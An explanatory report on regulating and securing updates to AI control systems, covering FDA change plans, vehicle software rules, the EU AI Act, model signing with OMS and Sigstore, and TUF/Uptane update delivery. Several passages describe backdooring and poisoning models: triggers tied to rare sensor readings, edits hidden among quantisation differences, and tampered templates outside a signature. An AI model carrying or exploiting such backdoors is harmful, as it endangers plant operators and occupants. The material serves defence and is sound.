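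The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will make and check each change. It covers data management, retraining, performance tests with pass limits set in advance, and the update procedure. The FDA suggests a table that links every change to its methods, so that a reviewer can spot any change without a test. According to *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, the agency also recommends describing how the manufacturer will monitor the device in use and, where applicable, return it to an earlier version.

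In the third part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. It compares the device with each change against the unchanged device, then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect.

#### Two changes to an imaging system

The FDA illustrates the process with an imaging system that comes with an imaging drug and highlights possible cancers in real time. The system's plan allows retraining to make detection faster, provided that sensitivity (the share of real cases detected) and specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly cleared) stay above set levels.

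The manufacturer retrains the model, and the new version processes images 20% faster with statistically equivalent accuracy. The description of modifications includes this change, and the manufacturer followed the protocol and met its limits. Because both conditions are met, the manufacturer records the change in its quality system and releases the new version.

Next, the manufacturer wants a version of the software for a different dose of the drug. The plan does not mention that dose, and the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, so the manufacturer must make a new submission.

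A retrained model that missed its accuracy limit would pass the first question and fail the second. The manufacturer would have to follow the ordinary rules on device changes. Those rules would probably require a submission, because plans contain only changes that would otherwise need one. King & Spalding notes that a failed test blocks the change only if the failure is "unresolvable", and that a manufacturer may be able to show that the cause lay outside the plan.

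### How manufacturers have used the plans

Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, of which 28 (16.7%) had one. More than half of those 28 were in radiology. The share may have risen since, because the FDA published its final guidance on these plans only in December 2024. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* puts the total number of authorised AI devices at more than 1,247 by mid-2025.

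These counts don't show how many manufacturers have made a change under their plans. IMVARIA has done so. It makes Fibresolve, which analyses chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports on Fibresolve's second version. Some of its authors work for IMVARIA.

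The update was substantial. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 added a second neural network of a different type, which also takes in age, sex and a measure of lung capacity. When the lung measurement is missing, the software uses version 1 instead, as it did for 29 of the 300 patients in the test.

Both versions analysed the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 1 detected 34 of the 83 and version 2 detected 37, a gain in sensitivity of 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to +9.1). Specificity rose by 1.4 points. The plan allowed a loss of up to 10 points on either measure, so version 2 easily passed as no worse than version 1, but the data do not show that it is better.

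A 10-point margin is wide for a test that finds fewer than half the cases. If the result had been reversed and version 2 had found 31 patients, the interval would have run from −9.1 to +1.2, and version 2 would still have met the margin. However, the plan also required version 2 to meet the original device's fixed requirements, which included showing a sensitivity above 30%. With 83 patients, a one-sided test at the usual 5% level requires at least 33 detections, so version 2 would have failed that requirement.

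The company reused the patients from version 1's main trial, so the comparison between the two versions is fair. If it keeps choosing later versions by their results on those 300 people, the test will gradually become less informative about everyone else.

### Software updates for vehicles

Under UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, an authority audits the process a vehicle manufacturer uses to decide whether each update affects an approval. The manufacturer does not list future changes. The regulation is binding in countries that apply it, including the EU's members and Japan. The United States does not use type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle design before sale and the approval covers every vehicle built to that design.

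The audited process is called a software update management system. The manufacturer must show that it can identify every software version and the hardware it runs on, find the vehicles that need an update, check that the update is compatible with them, and trace its effects on other systems. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can check the process at any time during that period.

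For each update, the manufacturer must assess and record whether it affects a type-approved system. The manufacturer checks whether the update would change any entry in the documents supporting the approval, whether the original test results still cover the vehicle, and whether the update adds, alters or enables a function that was absent or switched off when the authority approved the design. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer goes back to the authority, which may extend the approval, require a new one or ask for more tests.

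A manufacturer can normally correct the radio's display without applying to the approval authority. A retrained lane-keeping model may require an application because it is part of what the steering approval covers under UN Regulation No. 79. If the new model steers more sharply than the approved documents state, the manufacturer needs at least an extension of the approval. If the model stays within what the documents state and the old test results still hold, the manufacturer can install it and keep the assessment for the authority to inspect.

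The RX software identification number, or RXSWIN, connects the software to the approval. The X stands for the number of a regulation, so the steering software has an R79SWIN. If the manufacturer stores the number in the vehicle, an inspector can read it through the standard diagnostic port. Otherwise, the manufacturer can declare the software versions to the authority. The manufacturer must change the number when a software change leads to an extension of the approval or a new approval.

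Two cars can therefore have the same number but different software, if the updates that separate their versions did not affect the approval. Because the number identifies only the approval, the manufacturer keeps a register of the software versions covered by each number, with data for checking that the files are intact. The owner of a cooling plant could do the same by numbering each approval and listing under it the hash of every release it covers, since a hash identifies the software itself.

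The weakness of this approach is that the manufacturer judges its own updates. An auditor who visits every three years can check that the process exists and sample its decisions, but cannot redo them all.

### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. An AI controller can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift, that needs third-party assessment under other EU law. It can also be high-risk because the Act lists its use, and the list includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

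In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* narrowed the meaning of "safety component". The term no longer includes a system used solely for performance optimisation, efficiency or automation, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A model that reduces an office cooling plant's electricity bill, with independent interlocks beneath it, is probably outside the high-risk rules. A model that runs a district heating network could be subject to them if its failure might leave homes without heat in winter.

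A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. It needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. The provider is whoever develops the system or sells it under their own name. For heating and the other utilities on the list, the provider carries out the new assessment internally, without an outside body.

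The Act also has an exception that resembles the FDA's plans. If a system continues to learn in service, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the description must be. "The model will be retrained on recent data" might be enough, or the provider might need to state the data sources, tests and pass limits. Until standards settle this, the more detailed description is safer.

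Khan and Saeed propose treating retraining as a substantial change when it alters clinically relevant performance recorded in the technical documentation. This is their interpretation, not settled law. They apply it to a medical system built on another company's language model. When that company retrains its model, the medical system's decisions shift even though the hospital has changed nothing, and Khan and Saeed would require a new assessment. A contract obliging the supplier to announce such changes would help.

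Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes over the provider's duties, so an owner who retrains a purchased controller could become responsible for its conformity assessment. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must then supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. These duties do not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

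#### Logs and monitoring

High-risk systems must automatically record events throughout their lifetime, including events that help identify risks or a substantial modification. Khan and Saeed recommend that medical systems log model versions, inputs, outputs, times and human overrides, which is close to what an engineer needs to find drift. But the minimum retention period of six months is much too short for this. The valve in the cooling branch took twenty months to reach its limit, so an owner who deleted logs after six months would have lost the record of how it behaved when clean.

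Providers must also monitor their systems after sale according to a written plan. The European Union dropped a provision for a binding template for this plan, and the European Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

#### Dates and older systems

The 2026 amendments, which came into force on 27 July, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. The articles on new assessments and monitoring plans are not explicitly postponed, but they depend on a system being classified as high-risk, so they have little practical effect before those dates.

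The amendments moved machinery to a part of the Act where few provisions apply directly, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the Act's provisions on logs and monitoring, among others, but need not reflect its article on new conformity assessments. The Machinery Regulation has its own definition of a substantial modification, based on whether an unplanned change creates a new hazard or increases a risk.

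A system already in service before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For example, a high-risk controller that a company installs in a heating network in June 2027 could run for 20 years without meeting the requirements if nobody significantly changes its design. The amendments leave it unclear whether retraining the same model on new data is a significant change. An owner who fears that it is has a reason not to retrain a drifting model, when the rules should encourage retraining.

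### Gaps in US defence procurement

Software can pass through many reviews without anyone specifying when a model needs retraining. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined the Software Acquisition Pathway, the US Department of Defense's main route for buying software. They followed two hypothetical procurement programmes, one for an AI system and one for conventional software, through the documents and decisions of the planning phase. At each step they asked whether the department's rules gave explicit, partial or no support for needs specific to AI.

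The pathway handled delivery in small increments and general cybersecurity well. It gave weak or no direction on training data, tracing models, when to retrain, and managing performance drift. Supplementary documents filled some gaps, but staff would have to find them and decide how they applied, so two programme offices could monitor similar models quite differently. Lugo and Davis recommend adding an AI route within the existing pathway and improving the documents programmes must already produce.

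The study analyses the rules, so it doesn't establish how well programmes monitor drift in practice. A programme may have excellent monitoring because its engineers insisted on it, or may ignore a clear instruction. The study does show that a programme could satisfy the pathway and still have no agreed procedure for a model that has drifted. The department requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI systems in the 2026 financial year, so this gap could affect a lot of equipment.

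### What is binding

| Field | Law or binding rule | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | New submission for significant changes, unless an approved plan covers them | Recommended contents of a plan |
| Vehicles, where UN Regulation 156 applies | Audited update process, assessment of each update, register of software versions | UN documents on interpreting the regulation |
| High-risk AI in the EU | New assessment after a substantial modification, logs, monitoring plan | Commission guidance and template for the monitoring plan |
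| US defence software | The department's instructions to its own programmes | Toolkits and advice on testing AI |

Guidance on drift is often less firm than the rules on changes. *From Bench to Bedside* notes that the FDA's advice on monitoring AI devices for data drift is in a 2025 draft. A manufacturer can therefore have a legally approved plan for retraining its model but only draft advice on detecting when the model needs retraining.

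### Foreseen changes and accumulated ones

The best argument for approving changes in advance is that it shortens the time a faulty model stays in use. Suppose hospitals replace their scanners and a diagnostic model becomes less accurate. A manufacturer with a suitable plan can retrain the model and release it as soon as it passes the tests, while one without must also wait for a review. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, warns that without well-designed plans, regulatory bottlenecks could keep improvements from patients.

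A plan also makes changes more predictable for users, because the FDA recommends that the labelling mention the plan and describe each change made under it.

But a plan covers only what somebody foresaw. When the cooling plant was commissioned, an engineer could have predicted worn-out chillers and new sensors, but hardly anyone would have expected an office floor to become a server room or a software upgrade to start rounding a measurement. The changes missing from a plan are likely to include the most dangerous ones, because nobody has thought about them. A vaguer plan would cover more of these changes, but the regulator would be approving changes it had not assessed.

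Controllers that learn continuously fit this system badly because, as *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* warns, they can diverge from the version the FDA reviewed. The FDA will consider plans with automatic updates and suggests setting boundaries on them. King & Spalding doubts that this is enough, because the guidance still calls for verification and validation of the entire device after each change. A manufacturer would have to automate that work for a model that updates every five minutes. A lighter check seems unlikely to justify using such a model on patients, even though full testing is inconvenient for the manufacturer.

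Many small permitted changes can also add up to a system that no regulator has reviewed. A fixed minimum like Fibresolve's guards against successive small losses, but interactions between changes are harder to catch. Suppose the chilled water at the cooling plant is never warmer than 7 °C, and server rooms overheat when it reaches 13 °C. If a chiller trips, the water warms by 1 °C a minute, which leaves six minutes. The standby chiller needs four minutes to start. Now consider two changes in a plan:

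| Version | Time before overheating | Start-up time | Spare time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 min | 4 min | 2 min |
| Water allowed up to 8.5 °C, to save electricity | 4.5 min | 4 min | 0.5 min |
| Gentler start-up, to reduce wear | 6 min | 5 min | 1 min |
| Both changes | 4.5 min | 5 min | −0.5 min |

Changes that each pass when engineers test them against the original controller can still overheat the server rooms when combined. A plan with six optional changes has 15 pairs and 64 possible combinations, so the FDA's advice to keep the list short makes sense.

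The FDA asks for an impact assessment that covers the combined effect of all the changes, which should catch this case. But the manufacturer writes that assessment before making any of them, when it can only estimate how a future model will behave. King & Spalding reports that if the manufacturer later makes a submission for something else, the agency will not review the earlier changes again as long as they stayed within the plan. The FDA does guard against changes accumulating from one product to the next. When another manufacturer seeks clearance by comparing its device with one that has a plan, it must use the version from before any changes under the plan.

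The EU's definition of a substantial modification has a similar weakness. It concerns the effect of a change and gives no method for adding up a series of changes. UN Regulation 156 requires a manufacturer to consider whether the original test results still cover the updated vehicle. This requirement is better for catching accumulated changes if the manufacturer considers the whole vehicle and not just the latest update.

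An owner who writes a plan for a controller can limit how far changes accumulate before a full review. For example, after five permitted changes or two years, whichever comes first, engineers would test the complete current version against every claim in the original approval. Someone who had not approved the individual changes would then decide whether the approval still stands. A simulated chiller trip with both changes installed would reveal the missing half minute.

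## What a signed release contains and what the signature proves

An owner who has tested and approved a release needs a way to check, years later, that the plant is still running it. A signature lets the owner check the files it covers. If it covers only the weights, it leaves out much of what determines the controller's actions.

### The same weights with different settings

Consider a toy model with only two weights, 50 and 20, which sets a fan speed in percent from the outdoor temperature T:

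fan speed = 50 + 20 × (T − 15) / 10

The numbers 15 and 10 scale the input and are stored in a settings file, separate from the weights. At 25 °C, the approved controller runs the fan at 70%.

| Change | Fan speed at 25 °C |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| Scaling divides by 5 instead of 10 | 90% |
| Someone sets an upper limit of 60% | 60% |
| New software delivers the temperature in °F (77) | 174%, which the fan treats as 100% |
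| Conversion rounds the weights to multiples of 6 | 66% |

Only the last change alters the weights, and even then the file on disk stays the same if the software rounds the weights as it loads them.

In a controller built on a language model, the prompt and tools affect behavior as much as scaling and limits do here. Deleting one sentence from the prompt can remove a limit, and adding a tool can let the model start a pump it could previously only monitor. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that succeeds when a defender has signed only part of a release. People often edit the templates and metadata around a model after signing, so an attacker can change them without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole release and verifying it at each use would stop the attack. For a hosted model, the owner can sign only the prompt and the list of tools.

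The file that runs may not be the one the developer signed. People run quantised language models, which are lower-precision copies, on their own computers. Often someone other than the developer makes the copy, and the developer's signature doesn't cover it. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded repositories of such files on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. None fully recorded the software build and compiler settings used for the conversion, so nobody could rebuild the file from the published record and confirm that it was a faithful copy.

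These settings affect the result. When Liu and Tsai ran the same conversion program on two types of processor, the files differed in three of four formats because one processor rounded once where the other rounded twice. Turning off one compiler option made the files identical and had no measurable effect on quality in the one model they tested.

An attacker can hide changes among the differences between honest builds of a model. In a model with 1.1 billion weights in the affected format, about two million small random edits could pass as such differences. Edits aimed at particular words changed the model's answer in two of three trials without detection. If honest rebuilds match exactly, even one edit changes the hash. An owner should therefore sign the converted file that the controller loads, and whoever converted it should sign a record of the source file, the tool version and the settings.

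### A manifest for the cooling controller

The manifest for release 7, the model engineers retrained for the new chiller, might list these files. The hashes are invented, except the one for the water limit.

| File | Contents | SHA-256 begins |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The retrained model, as converted for the plant's computer | 91d0b7e4 |
| Inputs | The sensor for each input, with units, scaling and averaging | c3385a1f |
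| Water limit | Highest chilled-water target the model may set, in °C: 8 | 2c624232 |
| Other limits | Pump and fan speeds, largest change per cycle | 70be42d9 |
| Software | Control program 3.4 with its libraries | e81f6c05 |
| Fallback | Fallback controller 2.3 and its settings | 5ad97730 |
| Drift thresholds | Reference means and standard deviations; daily CUSUM with k = 0.25 and h = 10 | 0b64ef12 |
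| Equipment | Serial numbers of the chillers, type of control computer | d7729ac8 |
| Revalidation record | Tests, results, exceptions, permitted conditions, approvers, expiry | 36fc015e |

The drift thresholds belong in the release because raising the threshold h from 10 to 30 can silence an alarm without changing the model. The fallback belongs there because the tests covered takeover by version 2.3, and another version might respond differently. The equipment list limits the release to this plant, so that nobody copies it to a similar plant with smaller chillers and assumes the approval still applies.

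The revalidation record identifies release 7 by a hash beginning 4be190c7, which is the hash of the list of all the other files. It cannot be the hash of the full manifest, because the manifest contains the record's hash and the record would have to contain a number that depends on its own contents. The engineers freeze the files, hash the list, run the tests and write the record. Then they add the record to the manifest and sign.

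A manifest also makes releases easy to compare. If release 8 has a new water limit and a new revalidation record but the same hashes everywhere else, a reviewer knows that the model is unchanged. If ENEOS and Yokogawa had published two manifests, outsiders would know what changed at Yokkaichi after the maintenance shutdown.

### OpenSSF Model Signing

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is an open format for signing a set of files as one unit. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, published the specification in June 2025, and Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that it works for models of any type and size. The steps for signing are:

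1. A program computes the hash of every file in the release folder.
2. It lists each file's path with its hash, in a standard form so that the same files always produce the same list.
3. It puts the list into an in-toto statement. In-toto is an open format for claims about software, and each statement includes a label for the kind of claim it makes.
4. It places the statement in an envelope, a small data structure that holds the statement and the signature together, and signs it with the private key.
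5. It saves the envelope in a bundle with the material that a verifier will need, such as a certificate. The bundle is a separate file, so signing doesn't alter the model.

The format does not yet have a working place for extra information such as drift thresholds. The owner can store this information in files instead, as in the sample manifest, because OMS hashes every file in the folder.

Signing the list as a whole also prevents people from mixing releases. If each file had its own signature, someone could combine the weights of release 7 with the input scaling of release 6, and every signature would still be valid. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives this as one reason older methods of signing files individually don't suit models.

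To verify a release, a program checks that the signer is someone the owner accepts, that the signature matches the statement, and that every file still has the listed hash. The owner has to specify the accepted signers in advance rather than rely on a public key in the bundle, because an attacker can sign a bad release with a new key and include the matching public key. The program should also reject files that are not on the list, in case the control software loads an extra settings file left in the folder.

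*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again at publication. The first signature exposes any tampering between those two points. CoSAI also recommends verifying the signature as close as possible to use, ideally just before the software loads the model into memory.

### Changing the upper temperature limit

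The water-limit file contains a single character, 8, and its SHA-256 hash begins 2c624232. If a technician changes the 8 to 9 to reduce the load on the chillers, the hash begins 19581e27 instead. Anyone can check both values with a hash program, as long as the file contains no line break.

This one character matters because, in the earlier example of a chiller trip, starting from 9 °C instead of 8 °C removes the one spare minute before the server rooms overheat.

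At the next verification, the signer is acceptable and the signature still matches the statement, because the technician did not change the bundle. But the program computes 19581e27 instead of the expected 2c624232, so the release fails. Red Hat got the same result when it signed and verified a language model, deleted the model's configuration file and ran the check again. The check ended with "Verification failed with error: Signature mismatch".

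The technician could also add the new hash to the signed list. The files would then match the list, but the signature would no longer match the statement, and making a new signature requires the private key. The legitimate route is to create release 8, test hot-day operation and fallback takeover at the new limit, write a new record and have the approvers sign.

Verification covers only what the software reads from the signed files. If an operator can raise a limit on a control-room screen and the software keeps the new value in memory, every hash will still match. The software should therefore read the limit only from the signed file and let operators choose any target below it.

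### Keys, certificates and short-lived identities

OMS supports several ways of managing keys, the simplest of which is a key pair that the owner generates. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the software that implements the format, can use a private key stored in a hardware device. To check a signature, the plant needs only the matching public key, which is one small file. But a bare key includes no name or expiry date, so the owner has to keep a separate record of who held it. The plant also gets no warning if somebody steals the private key.

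A certificate is a signed statement from a certificate authority that a public key belongs to a named person or organisation until a certain date. A plant that stores the authority's root certificate can accept a new engineer's signature without first receiving that engineer's key. The authority can also revoke a certificate before it expires.

Sigstore, an open-source project, avoids long-lived signing keys. An engineer logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, and the signing program creates a key pair in memory. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a short-lived certificate that links the public key to the account. The program signs the release and records the signature and certificate in a public log. The private key is never saved to disk. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that users can still verify the signature after the certificate expires, because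 the log entry shows that the signer used the certificate while it was valid.

The log also makes misuse easier to detect. If a rogue employee signs a model in the company's name, the signature appears in a log that nobody can edit unnoticed. Sigstore's *Threat Model* warns that detection depends on somebody monitoring the log. An owner who does not want to publish who signs what, and when, can run a private Sigstore, but fewer outsiders will then be able to notice tampering with the log.

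A site without internet access has to bring in whatever the check requires:

| Method | What the signer needs | What the isolated plant needs | What the plant can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key pair | Private key, preferably in hardware | Public key | Theft of the key |
| Certificate | Private key and certificate | Root certificate and names of accepted signers | Revocations since the last import |
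| Public Sigstore | Internet connection and an account | Bundle, trusted root file and expected identity | Revocations and suspicious log entries since the last import |
| Private Sigstore | Connection to the owner's servers | The same, with the owner's own root file | The same |

The trusted root file contains the keys for checking Sigstore's certificates and log entries. GitHub's *verify attestations offline*, a guide to checking signed software builds, advises generating a new file with every import of signed material. Releases signed before the file was generated will still verify, but Sigstore's operators usually change keys a few times a year, and signatures made with newer keys can't be verified with an old file. Staff at the plant also won't know if the operators have revoked a key since the last import.

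Some tools need a network connection when an engineer might not expect it. NVIDIA's *artifact verification* describes another signing tool that checks the log entry by default, even when the public key is stored locally. It works fully offline only if the trusted root data is already on the machine. An engineer should test the whole procedure with the network cable unplugged before relying on it.

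According to Sigstore's instructions for verifying downloads, users also have to specify the Sigstore service, identity provider and account they expect. If the owner checks only that some Google account signed the release, anyone with a Google account can sign one that passes. For a single isolated cooling plant, a key pair stored in hardware or a private certificate authority is probably easier to run. Sigstore makes more sense for a supplier that signs many releases online for customers who need to know where the releases came from.

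### Adoption

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all of its own models in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, and claims that this made it the first major model hub to offer signatures. Version 1.0 of the signing library followed at the start of April. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the OMS specification, reported in 2025 that Google was prototyping its own use. The library's 10 October 2025 release was still labelled "alpha", a term for early software.

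Fewer people seem to check signatures than make them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (July 2026), a study of how servers load models, found that although NVIDIA and others sign their models, the check must still be enforced manually when a server downloads one. Red Hat sells software that can add the check automatically. These examples come from model catalogues and data centres, so they show that the format works on large models but don't show whether industrial plants use it.

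NVIDIA's catalogue shows a "Signed" badge next to each signed model, but the badge does not verify the copy on a user's disk. To verify that copy, users following NVIDIA's guide download the model, the signature and NVIDIA's public certificate from the catalogue's service. An intruder who controlled the service could replace all three. An owner can reduce this risk by obtaining the certificate once, confirming it through another channel and keeping it for later checks.

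### Signed claims about data and tests

CoSAI describes a signature as a claim by a named party and divides claims into three kinds. An integrity claim is that a model has a certain hash. A provenance claim is that someone made the model by a certain process from certain inputs. A property claim is any other claim about the model, such as its score on a test.

At the cooling plant, the engineer who trained release 7 could sign a provenance claim containing the hashes of the plant log, the simulator and the training program. The control engineer who tested the release could sign a property claim that it spent 0.1 percentage points more time off target than release 6 over 200 paired days. The operations manager would sign the release itself. Because each claim has its own signer, an error in the tests would not cast doubt on who supplied the data.

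CoSAI suggests setting a policy on which signers to trust for which claims, and having software enforce it. If a claim turns out to be false, the owner trusts that signer less in future. The policy can also include rules unrelated to signatures. CoSAI's example is a ban on models in the pickle format, because pickle files can run hidden code when opened.

Part of this scheme is still only planned. CoSAI sets out three levels of maturity. The first covers the integrity of single models, the second covers signed links between a model and those it came from, and the third covers structured claims that software checks automatically. The OMS library supports the first level, and in September 2025 its developers still intended to add provenance claims. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) explores how publishers could also prove properties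 of their training data. The conference slides for the paper describe cryptographic proofs of whether a particular item was in the training set. If a flow meter is found to have been faulty for 11 days, such proofs could show that its readings from those days were left out.

CoSAI's paper sometimes overstates what signing does. It says that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability", which cannot be right, because a producer can sign a model after careless testing. The signature would then make it harder for the producer to deny having released the model. The paper's preference for OMS is unsurprising, because its editors include staff of Google and NVIDIA, which helped to develop that format.

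### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with access to a particular private key signed exactly these bytes. With Sigstore, it also shows that the signer had logged in to a particular account at a particular time. Sigstore's threat model explicitly excludes any guarantee that the right person was using the account, that the person should have signed, or that the software is "good".

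| Statement about release 7 | Does the signature prove it? | What else the owner needs |
|---|---|---|
| The files are the ones somebody signed | Yes | Nothing |
| The operations manager signed them | Only if nobody else could use the key | Control over access to the key |
| The revalidation record is unchanged | Yes, since signing | Nothing |
| The results in the record are true | No | An independent review or repeat of the tests |
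| The training data was accurate | No | Sensor calibration and checks on the data |
| The controller is safe | No | Tests, limits and interlocks |
| The release suits the plant today | No | Drift monitoring and a current approval |
| Release 7 is the newest approved release | No | A list of current releases |

The last row is easy to overlook. Release 5's signature is also valid and will stay valid, even if the owner withdrew the release because it let a server room overheat.

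Automatic signing weakens even the signature's link to a person. If a build server signs every model that comes out of training, the signature shows only that the server ran. The *security model* for PyPI, the main public collection of Python software, warns that signed attestations do not replace limits on who can start the publishing process. The approval signature at the plant should therefore require a deliberate act by the person who approves the release.

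### Poisoned models with valid signatures

The main objection to signing is that a harmful model can come from its legitimate publisher. An employee might corrupt the training data, or an intruder might change the model before the publisher signs it. The SolarWinds attack of 2020 illustrates this problem better than it illustrates stolen signing keys, which is how CoSAI uses it. The intruders inserted malicious code while SolarWinds was building its software, and the company then signed the result with its own certificate, so customers who verified the signature still received the malicious code.

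Testing may not find the damage. An attacker could train the cooling model to stop the pumps when it receives a combination of readings that occurs once in a million decisions. The 3,000 simulated episodes in the revalidation record contain 144,000 decisions, which would have only about a 13% chance of including that combination even if they were independent. An attacker who can falsify a sensor reading could then produce the combination at will. Engineers also can't find the trigger by reading the weights. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain Problem* (2026) argues that no tools can reliably detect tampering or backdoors in models. Semgrep is a security company with an interest in the subject, but the tests in the revalidation record give no reason to doubt this claim.

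Attackers can also use quantisation to hide an attack. Liu and Tsai describe earlier research in which an attacker prepares the original weights so that the model behaves normally until somebody quantises it. Nobody tampers with the conversion itself, so an independent rebuild matches and every signature is valid. Liu and Tsai tried the published attack code on one small model without success and did not investigate further. Engineers can still reduce the risk by running their tests on the quantised model.

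Defenders of signing reply that signed records help after someone discovers the poisoning. Suppose a supplier looks after 40 plants that have each had eight releases, and learns in year nine that a starting model it used for training was poisoned. If every release has a signed provenance claim with the hash of its starting model, the supplier can search the 320 records and find the affected releases the same day. Logs of which release ran where would show which plants need a recall. Without those records, the supplier would have to suspect all 40 plants or rely on the memory of whoever did the training.

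This reply is sound, but it depends on what the supplier recorded. An OMS signature that covers only the files does not list the starting model or the training data, so it would confirm which plants had the same file but not which releases descended from the poisoned one. A dishonest insider can also sign a false account of the training. A recall can begin only after someone has noticed the harm, so the plant still needs limits and interlocks that work whatever the model does.

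## Installing a release in stages and going back

After release 7 is signed, the owner still has to install it on the control computer without interrupting the cooling, prevent anyone from substituting a different release along the way, and keep a way to go back if the new controller performs badly.

### From the repository to the running controller

Suppliers keep approved releases in a repository, which is a server that plants download from. An installation at the cooling plant might go like this:

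1. An engineer downloads release 7, or carries it in on a drive if the plant has no internet connection.
2. A program verifies the signature, the hash of every file, the release number and the expiry date.
3. The program compares the manifest's equipment list with the plant. Release 7 needs the larger chiller in position 2, so a plant that still has the old chiller must refuse it.
4. The program writes the release to the inactive slot. The computer's disk has two slots, each large enough for a complete release, and release 6 stays in the other. The program then reads the new files back and hashes them again, in case the copying went wrong.
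5. The operator picks a safe moment, such as a mild night with a standby chiller ready to start. The fallback controller takes over while the computer restarts from the new slot.
6. The engineer checks that every sensor value arrives in the right units, that the stored reference cases produce the approved actions, and that the model's decisions are on time and within limits.
7. If all is well after 24 hours, the engineer accepts the release. Otherwise the plant goes back.

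Until step 7, the start-up program treats the new slot as a trial. If the controller crashes or loses power before then, the next start uses the old slot, even if the new release is too broken to report its own failure. But 24 hours is only long enough to expose faults that appear quickly, so the owner must also be able to return to an earlier release long after accepting the new one.

### Old, withheld and mismatched releases

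An attacker who controls the supplier's server cannot forge a signature but can choose which signed files to deliver. In a rollback attack, the attacker offers an old release, such as the withdrawn release 5. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps offering the release the plant already has, so that a correction never arrives. In a mix-and-match attack, the attacker combines parts that don't belong together, such as a new model and an old version of the software that delivers its sensor readings. Mistakes can do the same damage, for instance when a technician uses last year's drive.

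The Update Framework, or TUF, is an open specification that blocks these attacks by dividing the signing among four roles. The expiry periods in this table are examples for a plant with an internet connection:

| Role | What it signs | Where the key is | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that each role may use | Offline, with several people | 1 year |
| Targets | The size and hash of each approved file | Offline, with the approvers | 6 months |
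| Snapshot | The version number of every targets list | Offline | 3 months |
| Timestamp | The hash and version number of the latest snapshot | On a server that signs automatically | 7 days |

The plant's update program stores the version number of each list it has accepted. It fetches the timestamp first and rejects it if the signature is wrong, the version number has gone down or the expiry date has passed. It then checks the snapshot against the timestamp, the targets list against the snapshot, and the files against the targets list. An old list that offers release 5 fails because its version number is too low. Mixing lists from different dates fails because each list's version number must match the one in the snapshot. A freeze attack can continue only until the last genuine timestamp expires, after which the program reports that it can't confirm it is up to date.

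The timestamp key is the easiest to steal because it is on a server. A thief could use it to make an old snapshot look current until that snapshot expired, but not to approve a file.

Renewing signatures regularly takes work, and Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls it by far the most controversial part of the design, aimed at "a pretty narrow threat model". Weekly timestamps for 20 years require more than 1,000 signatures, and if one is missing, the plant can't install anything. But TUF's *Security* treats the expiry of trust unless somebody renews it as a basic principle. An isolated plant that imports files once a month needs timestamps that last about five weeks, so a withheld release could go unnoticed for that long. The plant also needs a reliable clock, because a computer whose clock is set to last year will accept last year's files.

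Under TUF, whoever builds the update system decides how it responds to an expired list. At the cooling plant, the program should block the installation and alert an engineer but leave the controller running, because an overdue timestamp does not make the current model worse.

#### Vehicles and small devices

A car contains many small computers from different suppliers, and two cars of the same model may need different software. Uptane, a standard that adapts TUF for vehicles, therefore uses two repositories. People control the image repository, which contains every approved file. The other repository, the director, is an automated server that looks up each vehicle in an inventory, works out which versions are compatible, and signs instructions for which file each computer should install. In the basic arrangement, the vehicle installs a file only if both repositories have signed for it.

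In Uptane, an intruder who takes over the director repository can choose only among approved files. Uptane also recommends that the image repository sign a release counter and a list of compatible hardware for each file, which stops the intruder from choosing an old version or one for a different computer. The design assumes that nobody takes over both repositories at once. A supplier with 40 cooling plants could use the same arrangement, with a director that sends release 7 only to plants with the larger chiller.

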